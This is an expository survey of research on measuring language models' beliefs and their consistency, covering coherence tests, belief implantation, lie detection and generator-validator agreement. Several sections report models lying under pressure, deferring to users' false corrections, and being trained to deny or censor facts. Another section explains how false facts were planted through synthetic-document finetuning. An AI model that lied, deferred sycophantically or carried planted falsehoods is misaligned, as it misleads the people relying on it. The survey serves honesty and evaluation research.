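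That distance can also help find errors without an answer key. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how probable each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. A model's answers were more likely to be wrong on items where it was persistently incoherent, and longer reasoning did not change the incoherence. A tester with thousands of unlabelled facts could start by checking those on which the model is incoherent.

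### BeliefBank: repairing contradictions with a solver

BeliefBank, the 2021 system for repairing contradictions among a model's answers, worked in four steps.

1. The model, a question-answering system called Macaw, judged a statement such as "a poodle is a dog". BeliefBank stored the statement, the verdict and the model's confidence, for example 0.9.
2. The researchers supplied 2,612 rules, each with a penalty for breaking it. Some were implications (if something is a dog, it has a tail) and others were exclusions (nothing is both a dog and a bird).
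3. BeliefBank treated each verdict as a rule too, with a penalty based on the model's confidence. Overruling a confident answer therefore cost more than overruling a hesitant one.
4. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver searched for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, and BeliefBank changed its stored verdicts to match.

In one case, the model accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Breaking the rule that trees are plants costs 1.0, and so does breaking the exclusion between plants and vertebrates, which counts once in each direction. With these invented numbers, the solver would compare the following options:

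| Change to the stored verdicts | Cost of overruling the model | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A pine is not a vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A pine is not a plant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| A pine is neither a plant nor a tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver would drop "vertebrate", as it did in the real case. But many weak rules can outweigh a correct answer. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice, which the rules treated as weak evidence of being a cat.

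Kassner and colleagues also tried adding the model's earlier answers to the prompt. Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but changed its answer to no when the prompt included its earlier verdict that swallows are not fish. After all the questions, they measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for true statements, and consistency, the share of applicable rules that the verdicts obeyed.

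| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Reminders chosen at random from the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

These were large gains for 2021, but the experiment favoured the solver. People labelled only some of the 12,525 test statements by hand, and the researchers derived the other labels from the same rules that the solver enforced. Making the model's verdicts obey those rules would therefore bring them closer to the answer key almost automatically. The model was also strongly inclined to say yes. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. A higher threshold for yes might have removed many of the errors that the solver removed, but the researchers didn't try one.

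The repaired set is also hard to describe as the model's own beliefs. The solver changed a list of stored answers but not the model, so Macaw's own answer would presumably still be that a pine is a vertebrate. The rules also came from outside the model, mostly from a database of common-sense facts that the researchers filtered by hand. Kassner and colleagues therefore attribute the beliefs to "the overall system".

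Reminders come closer to changing the model's own answer, because the model gives the new answer itself. But wrong reminders also changed its answers. With an earlier mistake in the prompt, "A poodle is not a mammal", Macaw stopped answering yes when asked whether a poodle is a dog.

Kassner and colleagues suggest asking the model for the rules as well, with questions such as "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" This version is more useful to a tester because it can reveal contradictions that don't depend on anyone else's rules. For example, a model contradicts itself if it accepts that a pine is a plant, that a pine is a vertebrate, and that nothing is both. The tester should record the contradiction and keep the original verdicts, because the solver's choice of which verdict to drop isn't evidence of which one the model would drop.

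### Pressing a false correction

Coherence tests examine a model's verdicts at one moment. If a user then disagrees and the model switches to a false answer, it might only be going along with the user, or it might keep giving that answer for the rest of the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) separates these cases with a protocol called Knowledge Answer Divergence.

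The protocol starts with 1,500 factual questions and keeps only those that a model answers correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then argues for a plausible false answer over up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the false answer confidently, then insisting, and finally appealing to authority. As soon as the model explicitly adopts the false answer, the researchers save the conversation. They then ask the question again separately, once in a continuation of that conversation and once in a new one.

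Two of the eight small models they ran locally show why the follow-up matters:

| | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered correctly in both wordings | 67 | 313 |
| False answer adopted under pressure | 62 (92.5%) | 300 (95.8%) |
| Correct afterwards, same conversation | 62 (100%) | 24 (8.0%) |
| Correct afterwards, new conversation | 54 (87.1%) | 267 (89.0%) |

The two models adopted wrong answers about equally often, but the Qwen model returned to the right answer every time it was asked again. Llama rarely did so until the conversation was no longer in its context.

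Asking the question in a new conversation is a weaker test than it may seem. Talking to a model doesn't change its weights, so the test mainly checks whether the model can still answer when the wording is slightly different. Also, three of the Qwen model's eight failures were grading errors, in which the model gave the right answer in a full sentence but the grader accepted only a name.

The two follow-up questions differed in wording as well as history. To isolate the effect of the history, Dutta and colleagues took 46 of Llama's adoptions and kept the final question the same. Llama was right in 16 cases with the full conversation and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The conversation therefore had a large effect on Llama, but the researchers found no clear effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested the same way. Llama's score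 with the full conversation also varied between runs. An earlier run, which differed in technical details such as the order of the fields in the required output, gave 7 of 46.

A model that gives a false answer under pressure doesn't always endorse it when the conversation continues. An earlier experiment with five models continued the full conversation in 126 cases where a model had adopted a false answer. The models then gave the right answer in 68 cases, endorsed the false one in 20, refused or hedged in 36, and gave some other answer in 2. How often models adopted the false answer depended on how the pressure was applied. On average, twelve alternative methods lowered the adoption rate by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with the standard contradiction.

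A belief should also respond to evidence, as Schwitzgebel's definition allows, so a model that never changed its answer would fail too. Dutta and colleagues tested this on 115 adoptions. When the user asserted the true answer without support, the models gave it in 108 cases. When the user asserted a false answer but supplied a checked passage that supported the true one, the models gave the true answer in only 24. Under both conditions, they mostly repeated the user's claim. A model that returns to the truth after a true correction may therefore be deferring to the user again. Only a test in which the user's claim conflicts with the evidence can distinguish deference from attention to the evidence.

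The protocol relies mainly on open questions. A tester could follow the same steps with validation questions, asking about both Paris and Lyon before and after the pressure. This would show whether the model had replaced one answer with the other or come to accept both.

### Implanted facts and the depth of a belief

A tester can't easily tell whether a model has absorbed an ordinary fact or only learned to repeat it. To study the difference, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news events, some were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and some were obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

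The researchers compared three methods of implanting a fact. The simplest was a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, written to be as convincing as possible. Mechanistic editing changed selected weights to link a subject to a new object. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

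Some tests never mentioned the implanted claim. For example, after implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the belief directly. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

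| Method | Carried over to related tasks | Survived challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly | No |
| Mechanistic editing | No | No |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Yes, except for many obvious falsehoods |

Only training on documents produced beliefs that did well on both kinds of test. More reasoning did little to dislodge them. A Qwen model with implanted beliefs changed its position in at most 10% of cases with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

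Simple questions missed many of these differences. Open questions and two-option questions gave similar results, so adding one to the other would have revealed little. In a harder test, the model was shown full accounts of the true and false versions and asked which was correct. Neither the system prompt nor the documents produced much belief in the obvious falsehoods under this test. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

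The variety of the training documents mattered in a similar way. When the researchers asked about the fact directly, training on many paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents. It worked much worse when a task depended on the fact without asking about it. Two models could therefore answer yes to a validation question equally firmly, even though only one of them used the fact anywhere else.

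Slocum and colleagues also compared belief with pretence. A model told to pretend that a false fact was true did well on simple questions, but did worse when told to scrutinise its answers. They also created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. In these situations, the pretending model gave up the more plausible false facts about the past and the technical errors much more often than the model trained on documents did.

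For most types of fact, implanted beliefs were about as vulnerable as genuine knowledge to contrary evidence from a simulated web search. The document-trained model's belief fell sharply when the search returned a detailed account of the truth, but the original model was about as easily swayed by a detailed account of the falsehood. A sharp fall is therefore not enough to show that a belief is weak, and testers should first put some well-established facts through the same challenges.

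The model's internal states also gave mixed results. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes worked for most of the claims but failed on the most plausible ones, including every event dated after the model's original training data. Even a successful probe may have detected traces of the training documents rather than disbelief, since those documents used words of surprise unusually often.

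Another model judged most of the replies, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones, so the beliefs may have been less clear-cut than the results suggest. For a fact such as France's capital, a tester can use the same method without training the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for directions from the south of France to the capital. A model that accepts Paris as the capital should give directions to Paris.

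### Establishing a belief before looking for a lie

Ren and colleagues had to establish what a model believes in order to measure lying. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. A false statement from a model that doesn't know better is a mistake, so checking statements against an answer key isn't enough to identify lies.

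MASK contains about 1,500 examples. Each pairs a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a realistic prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers separately ask about the proposition in three neutral prompts. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another model works out what each reply implies about the proposition. If the neutral replies disagree or show no knowledge, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count the statement made under pressure as a lie.

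The two indirect questions make the check much stricter. If a model guessed yes or no at random, its answers would all agree a quarter of the time with three questions, but only one time in sixteen with five. As with paraphrases, shared biases probably make the real error rate higher. The check isn't needed when the system prompt supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK has no belief prompts for these cases, so they don't test parametric knowledge.

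The models that Ren and colleagues tested, all since superseded, lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of the examples in the main comparison. The automatic labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4% of 150 cases. As another check, the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its pressured statements, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time.

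These lie rates depend partly on how many beliefs a model has. Suppose two models each lie about half of the propositions on which they hold consistent beliefs. If one has such beliefs for 90% of the examples and the other for 60%, their lie rates will be 45% and 30%, and the model with fewer beliefs will look more honest. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so this may partly explain the finding that they were no more honest than small ones. Ren and colleagues also calculate lie rates without the "no belief" cases, which compares models more fairly.

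### Models trained to deny what they know

MASK treats a model's consistent answer to a neutral question as its belief. This fails if training has taught the model to answer neutral questions falsely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese open-weight models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused to answer or stated falsehoods, but occasionally told the truth. A tester who asked only the usual questions could easily conclude that the models didn't know these facts or believed something false.

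The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. They tried several ways to obtain the suppressed answers, such as leaving out the usual chat format, adding to the prompt 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, or training the model on general examples of honesty. For the smaller model, they pooled ten replies to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it. Honesty training raised the share of recovered facts from 26% to 73%.

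The training examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model these facts. This is strong evidence that the model already knew them. It is weaker evidence that the model became more honest in general, because training on ordinary chat data also made its replies more truthful. Any suitable further training may remove some of the censorship.

Asking the models to judge answers also worked, even without training. The researchers showed each model its own earlier replies, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. Both models separated truthful from untruthful replies almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. The results were worse when the researchers asked each model directly whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The larger model wrongly reported a problem more often, and the smaller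 one reported problems more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

A tester should therefore attribute a sensitive candidate answer to somebody else, which also avoids post-trained models' tendency to favour their own answers.

These verdicts may not depend entirely on knowing the facts. Censored replies often sound like official statements, and a model could learn to reject replies in that style without knowing which claims are false. Casademunt and colleagues also left out replies when their measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier. A stricter test would use short true and false candidates in the same neutral style. It would also need topics that a model always refuses to discuss, since the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully.

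## Comparing verdicts with the answers the model gives itself

A tester can also compare a model's verdicts with its own answers to open questions. For example, the tester asks "What is the capital of France?", copies the answer into a validation question, and asks the same model that question in a new conversation. If the model rejects its own answer, the tester knows without an answer key that at least one of the two replies is wrong.

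### Two repairs to the plain check

A model can pass this check by accepting every answer, so Li and colleagues, who studied generators and validators, proposed two fixes. Under either fix, a model that always gives the same reply scores about 50%.

The first is to ask for wrong answers as well as right ones. In one example, the model had to write a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and wrote 80167 and 98815. It then judged whether an answer was true. The model is consistent if it accepts what it meant to be right and rejects what it meant to be wrong. With equal numbers of both, its score is

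consistency = (H + (1 − F)) / 2,

where H is the share of its intended right answers that it accepts, and F is the share of its intended wrong answers that it accepts. This is the formula for balanced accuracy, with the model's intentions in place of an answer key.

The second repair, which the researchers used for factual questions, is to shuffle the options. When asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, the model wrote "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as a misleading one. It then had to choose between the two, which were labelled A and B in random order.

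Both repairs let the model choose its own wrong answers. An obviously wrong answer, such as "Banana", is easy to reject, and a model that doesn't know the right answer may write it by accident. Deliberate errors may also be easier to reject than the errors a model makes when it tries to answer correctly.

These were the results in June 2023:

| Model | Factual questions | Average over all tasks |
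|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 79.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9% | 59.9% |

GPT-4's average was low mainly because of two tasks that have little to do with facts. It scored 52% on writing in the voice of a persona that disagreed with the assignment, and 62% on changing one number in an equation to reach a given total. A model with accurate verdicts can still score low. On the equation task, Alpaca's verdicts were 97% accurate but only 44% of its answers were right, so much of its inconsistency must have come from correctly rejecting its own wrong answers.

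### Later results

Newer studies of self-agreement mostly test concepts rather than facts. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then judge in a separate query whether it was an example. In a second test, models wrote new questions related to an exam question, answered them both correctly and slightly incorrectly, and graded the answers. The published scores are scaled so that 1 means chance, and halving them gives the share of verdicts that didn't match:

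| Model | Mismatches on examples of concepts | Mismatches on answers to its own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |

GPT-4o and Claude were the least consistent models on the first test but the most consistent of these five on the second, so a model's consistency in one task is a poor guide to its consistency in another.

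In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Overall, the models accepted 94% of the examples they had written to be valid and rejected 83% of those they had written to be invalid. Mistral Large accepted 82% of its valid examples but rejected only 28% of its invalid ones, so it tended to accept both kinds. A test with only valid examples would have missed this. On a different task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too strict. It rejected every list in which it had included a wrong attribute, but accepted only 39% of the lists it had written to be entirely right.

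Random variation explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers repeated 200 cases five times each, 92% of the runs gave the most common result for their case.

Neither study gives a newer figure for factual questions than GPT-4's 95%. Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded questions that test a single fact, such as which tribe Crazy Horse led.

### Comparing all the candidates

Checking only the model's own answer reveals nothing about the answers it was less likely to give. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test in *RankAlign*. For every candidate in a test set, right or wrong, they calculate two scores. One is the log-odds of yes when the model judges the candidate. The other is the log-odds of producing it,

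ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the candidate's first token after the open question. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Two examples from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, show what this adds. After "Olives are a kind of", the model's most probable next word was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. The plain check would catch this contradiction because "fruit" is the model's own answer. The model also accepted that poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was an improbable completion of "A poodle is a kind of", ranking 554th when the researchers ordered all their examples by completion probability. The plain check would miss this mismatch because the model would normally complete the sentence with something else.

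The poodle example is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the olive example. Someone who knows that poodles are mammals would still say that a poodle is a kind of dog. The generator splits its probability among the right answers, so even a consistent model can have a correlation well below 1.

The correlation also depends on the mix of candidates. On category questions, Gemma's correlation was 0.76 overall, but 0.55 among right candidates and 0.45 among wrong ones. The overall figure is higher partly because both scores separate right candidates from wrong ones. The trivia test contained only right answers, so the fair comparison for its correlation of 0.19 is the 0.55 among right candidates on category questions.

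### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency through training. Their method, consistency fine-tuning, needs no answer key. It collects a model's answers and verdicts, keeps the pairs that agree, and trains the model to reproduce both. The retrained model then supplies new pairs for another round.

After three rounds, Alpaca-30B's consistency on factual questions had risen from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the accuracy of its verdicts had risen only from 65.4% to 69.6%. The share of its answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 66.3% to 67.5%. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, gave a slightly higher share of exact matches (68.4%).

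The trained model was therefore consistent on almost all questions but wrong on about a third. Even if every remaining inconsistency fell on a wrong answer, it would have stood by at least 89% of its wrong answers. (The true figure may differ somewhat, because exact matching also marks some right answers as wrong.)

Rodriguez and colleagues found that consistency fine-tuning barely improved their stricter measure. On trivia, Gemma accepted 81% of its own answers before the fine-tuning and 99.9% after it, but the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.20.

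Their own method, RankAlign, trains verdicts to follow the ranking of answers. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the model is clearly more likely to produce the answer in w. It then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β [ln P(Yes | w) − ln P(Yes | l)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as "Yes" becomes more probable for w than for l. Whether either answer is right doesn't enter into it.

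These are results before and after training. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if its first token is always the model's most probable and 0.5 if it is always the second:

| Model and questions | Correlation | Verdicts | Rank of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, categories | 0.76 → 0.94 | AUROC 0.970 → 0.935 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, synonyms | 0.58 → 0.77 | AUROC 0.861 → 0.870 | 0.18 → almost 0 |
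| Gemma 2 2B, trivia | 0.19 → 0.57 | Right answers accepted: 64% → 40% | 0.53 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, trivia | 0.19 → 0.65 | Right answers accepted: 64% → 0% | 0.55 → 0.53 |

On category questions, the correlation became nearly perfect, but the verdicts got worse at separating right candidates from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.935, so a random wrong candidate outscored a random right one 6.5% of the time instead of 3%. The method carries this risk because it trains the verdicts to favor a wrong answer wherever the model is more likely to produce that answer than a right one.

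After training, Llama rejected every right answer, even though its verdicts tracked its answers much better than before. This result has a different cause. The loss controls only the order of the scores, so training can push every candidate's score below the threshold for yes. A new threshold might fix this, but the trivia test contained no wrong answers, so it can't show whether the verdicts still separated right answers from wrong ones.

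Verdicts on synonyms improved slightly in Gemma and clearly in the two Llama models (AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.897 in one and to 0.887 in the other), so verdicts don't always get worse. But when Gemma had to produce a synonym, it almost stopped ranking the right ones near the top. The same weights produce answers and verdicts, so training one can damage the other.

### Moving answers towards verdicts

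If a model's verdicts are better than its answers, it makes more sense to train the answers to follow the verdicts. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a 2026 paper that Rodriguez also led, does this after correcting for how common each answer is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but a model produces the first much more often. Training it to produce both equally often would make its wording odd without making its answers more accurate.

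The correction comes from a theorem about an idealised agent. The theorem assumes that every possible answer is either valid or invalid. The agent is unsure which answers are valid, so it assigns a probability to each possible set of valid answers. To reply, it draws a set at random according to these probabilities, then gives an answer from inside the set if the user asks for a right answer, or from outside it if the user asks for a wrong one.

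Let p_V be the agent's probability that an answer is valid, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let s be the average probability that it chooses this answer when asked for a right one, in the cases where it takes the answer to be valid. Let s′ be the average probability that it chooses the answer when asked for a wrong one, in the cases where it takes the answer to be invalid. The overall probabilities of giving the answer are then

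p_right = p_V × s and p_wrong = (1 − p_V) × s′.

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_right / p_wrong) × r, where r = s′/s.

Nobody can measure r directly, so the method treats it as roughly 1. The log-odds of accepting an answer should then equal ln p_right − ln p_wrong, which is the corrected score for producing that answer.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that each of two names for a heart attack is valid. It uses "heart attack" 80% of the time when it takes that name to be valid, and "myocardial infarction" 10% of the time when it takes that one to be valid. The probabilities of producing them are therefore 0.76 and 0.095. If r is 1, the probabilities of giving them as wrong answers are 0.04 and 0.005. For each name, dividing the first probability by the second gives 19, which matches odds of 0.95 to 0.05, so the correction removes the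 effect of one name being more common than the other.

The training compares only answers to the same question, so r doesn't have to be 1 in practice, as long as it is the same for all of them. But for a fact with a single right answer, r probably differs between answers. Suppose that the agent's probabilities for the capital of Australia are 0.89 for Canberra, 0.10 for Sydney and 0.01 for Hobart. Since only one answer can be valid, s is 1 for each city, and the uncorrected probabilities already rank them properly. But when asked for a wrong answer, the agent might name Sydney in 60% of the cases where it takes Sydney to be wrong, and Hobart in only 2% of the cases where it takes Hobart to be wrong. The corrected scores are then ln(0.10/0.54), or −1.69, for Sydney and ln(0.01/0.0198), or −0.68, for Hobart. The correction puts Hobart above Sydney, although the agent considers Sydney ten times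 as likely.

The method therefore suits questions with many right answers, and the paper tests it on three such tasks: following detailed writing instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category. A version of the correction that takes less compute subtracts the log-probability of the answer with no question before it.

Correcting the scores improved the results even without training. On category questions, Gemma 2 9B's AUROC for producing right answers rose from 0.67 to 0.81, and the correlation with its verdicts rose from 0.32 to 0.48, so some of the apparent inconsistency had come from comparing the wrong quantities.

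Training then raised the correlation on the Python task from 0.22 to 0.76 in Gemma 4 31B, and the AUROC of its verdicts from 0.908 to 0.940. On category questions, verdict accuracy fell by one to three points, which is within the margin of error, so the method avoided the clear losses that RankAlign caused in some tests.

However, the training also used labelled right and wrong answers and dropped pairs in which the verdicts contradicted the labels. In one of the six comparisons, training on the labels alone separated right answers from wrong ones better than the full method did (AUROC 0.94 against 0.89). The paper also doesn't show that the model's single most probable answer improved, which is what most users would notice.

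### Whether agreement means reliability

When a tester shows a model its own answers, the share of wrong candidates is the model's own error rate, as Davidson and colleagues note. If the model answers a share g of questions correctly, accepts a share H of its right answers and accepts a share F of its wrong ones, then it accepts

gH + (1 − g)F

of its answers overall. A model with perfect verdicts accepts only the share g that is right. Its agreement with itself is therefore no higher than its accuracy, while a model that accepts everything agrees with itself completely.

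Suppose that a model answers 70% of questions correctly:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 69% | 91% |
| 90% | 71% | 84% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The more often a model's verdicts match its own answers, the less informative its acceptance of an answer becomes. In the last row, they match every time, so the verdicts add nothing to what the tester already knew from the answers. If a model learns to do this, its verdicts can no longer help catch errors in its answers.

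The 71% in the second row is a real figure from *Verification Mirage*, in which six small models accepted, on average, that share of wrong answers to questions about medical images. Hiding the candidate and making the model solve the problem again didn't help much. When the first answer was wrong, the second attempt gave the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. At most 6% ended up correct.

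Asking about a specific difference between two answers worked better. When an accepted answer conflicted with a fresh attempt, the researchers had the model examine the smallest visible detail that would decide between them, without showing it either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances and 12% of the correct ones. A tester could try something similar with facts, for example by asking where Australia's parliament meets instead of asking again whether Sydney is the capital.

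Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often each of the ten models repeated medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had confirmed. After controlling for scores on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. The odds of a mistake were about 12% higher for each 0.1 increase in the consistency score (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The evidence for this link is fairly weak. It comes from comparing only ten models, with a p-value of 0.036. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. In at least six of the twelve consistency tests, the consistent reply was "yes", so a habit of saying yes would also raise the score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this habit. One of these tests, in which a model should recognise that its own reasoning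 is incomplete, accounted for much of the association. The result is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't show that consistency causes errors.

Agreement can still be useful before a model is trained for it. Alpaca's answers to factual questions matched the reference about 10 percentage points more often when they passed the consistency check than when they failed it. This is why filtering by agreement can improve training data.

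A second model may provide a more independent check, but the model that answers best isn't necessarily the best judge. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at validating answers to hard questions, although Gemini was better at answering them. It also reports that as models improved, their ability to judge other models' answers grew faster than their ability to answer. A widening gap between a model's answers and its verdicts can therefore be a sign of progress.

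### Right answers in an unexpected form

Part of the apparent gap between answers and verdicts comes from exact matching, which marks some right answers to open questions as wrong because of their wording. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* gives the example of who owns the Villiers station on the Paris Métro. "RATP Group" and "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" name the same owner but don't match. Accepting approximate matches can rank a wrong answer above a right one, because "Paris" shares more text with the long name than "RATP Group" does.

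The researchers avoided the problem by restricting what a model could write. For each question, they took a list of possible answers from a database, with one official name for each. At every step, the model could choose only a token that continued a name on the list. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Model and questions | Free answers | Answers from the list |
|---|---|---|
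| Llama 3.1 70B, general knowledge | 32.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, specialised knowledge | 8.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | – | 33.0% |

With the list, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model did without it.

Only part of this gain comes from fairer grading. The list contains only answers of the right kind, so it also rules out some wrong answers and makes an open question more like multiple choice. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the larger model answered "marble" without the list and "Tuckahoe marble" when restricted to it. The list may have supplied the more specific answer. Grading the same unrestricted answers twice, once by exact matching and once by meaning, would isolate the effect of grading.

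Strict grading also makes a model's verdicts look worse than they are. Suppose a model answers 46 of 100 questions correctly, but exact matching credits only 32. The 68 answers marked wrong include 14 that are right. If the model accepts all 14, along with 30% of the 54 answers that really are wrong, it will appear to accept 44% of its wrong answers. The consistency check of Li and colleagues avoids this error because it uses no answer key. The correlation in RankAlign doesn't need one either but is still sensitive to wording, because a model may accept a name it would rarely use itself.

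## Why a model can recognise a fact that it cannot produce

Fairer grading of open answers narrows but doesn't close the gap between a model's answers and its verdicts. In the hidden-knowledge experiments, a probe sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Davidson and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap, and they separate facts from two other cases. A finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve because checking takes less computation, and a reader can admire a sonnet without being able to write one. But nothing in the name "Paris" shows that it is the capital of France, so a model checking that fact has to draw on the same weights it would use to answer the question.

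### Two possible replies against very many

To check a candidate answer, a model only has to choose between two tokens, whereas to answer an open question it has to choose among all the strings it could write and get every token right. If a name has four tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it produces the whole name only 41% of the time.

Partial knowledge also helps a model more when it checks an answer than when it produces one. Suppose a model knows that someone was born in April but not on which day. If it accepts any date in April and rejects all others, it will accept the right date and only 29 of the 364 wrong ones. If asked for the birthday, it would have to guess a day in April and would be right one time in thirty.

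A tester comparing recognition with production has to allow for guessing, which raises scores far more on verdicts than on open answers. A simple correction is H − F, where H is the share of right candidates the model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones it accepts. If the model judges every candidate correctly for some facts and accepts right and wrong candidates equally often for the rest, H − F is the share of facts it recognises. The tester can compare this with the share of open questions the model answers correctly.

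### A lower bound on wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a theorem that connects the two tasks. It says that

rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ.

V is the largest number of valid answers that any question has, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The classification error comes from a test in which half the candidates are valid answers drawn from the training distribution and half are wrong answers drawn uniformly at random. The classifier is derived from the model and accepts a candidate if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training examples that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own answers that it accepts.

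The proof adds up the model's wrong answers on each side of the probability threshold, 1/E. Let F be the share of wrong candidates the classifier accepts. Each of these accepted candidates has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a share F of the model's answers. Let 1 − H be the share of valid candidates the classifier rejects. Calibration means that about the same share of the model's answers, give or take δ, falls below the threshold. At most V of those answers are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so valid answers account for at most V/E of that share. The rest must be wrong. In total, the share of the model's answers that are wrong is therefore at least F + (1 − H) − V/E − δ, where F + (1 − H) is twice the classification error.

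The share of valid answers can exceed H − F by at most V/E + δ. For birthdays, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. A calibrated model therefore can't produce birthdays much more reliably than it can distinguish them from random dates.

The theorem doesn't imply that a model able to tell right answers from wrong ones can produce the right ones. For the model that knows only the month, H = 1 and F = 0.08, so the bound allows it to be right up to 92% of the time, but it is right only 3% of the time. The theorem is therefore consistent with recognition without recall, but it doesn't predict how often that happens.

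The bound weakens as the number of possible answers falls. For questions with exactly one right option among C, Kalai and colleagues prove a version in which the factor 2 becomes 2(1 − 1/C), and the classification error is the lowest that any model of the same family could reach. The factor is 1.5 with four options and 1 with two, so with two options the bound no longer implies that answering is harder than classifying.

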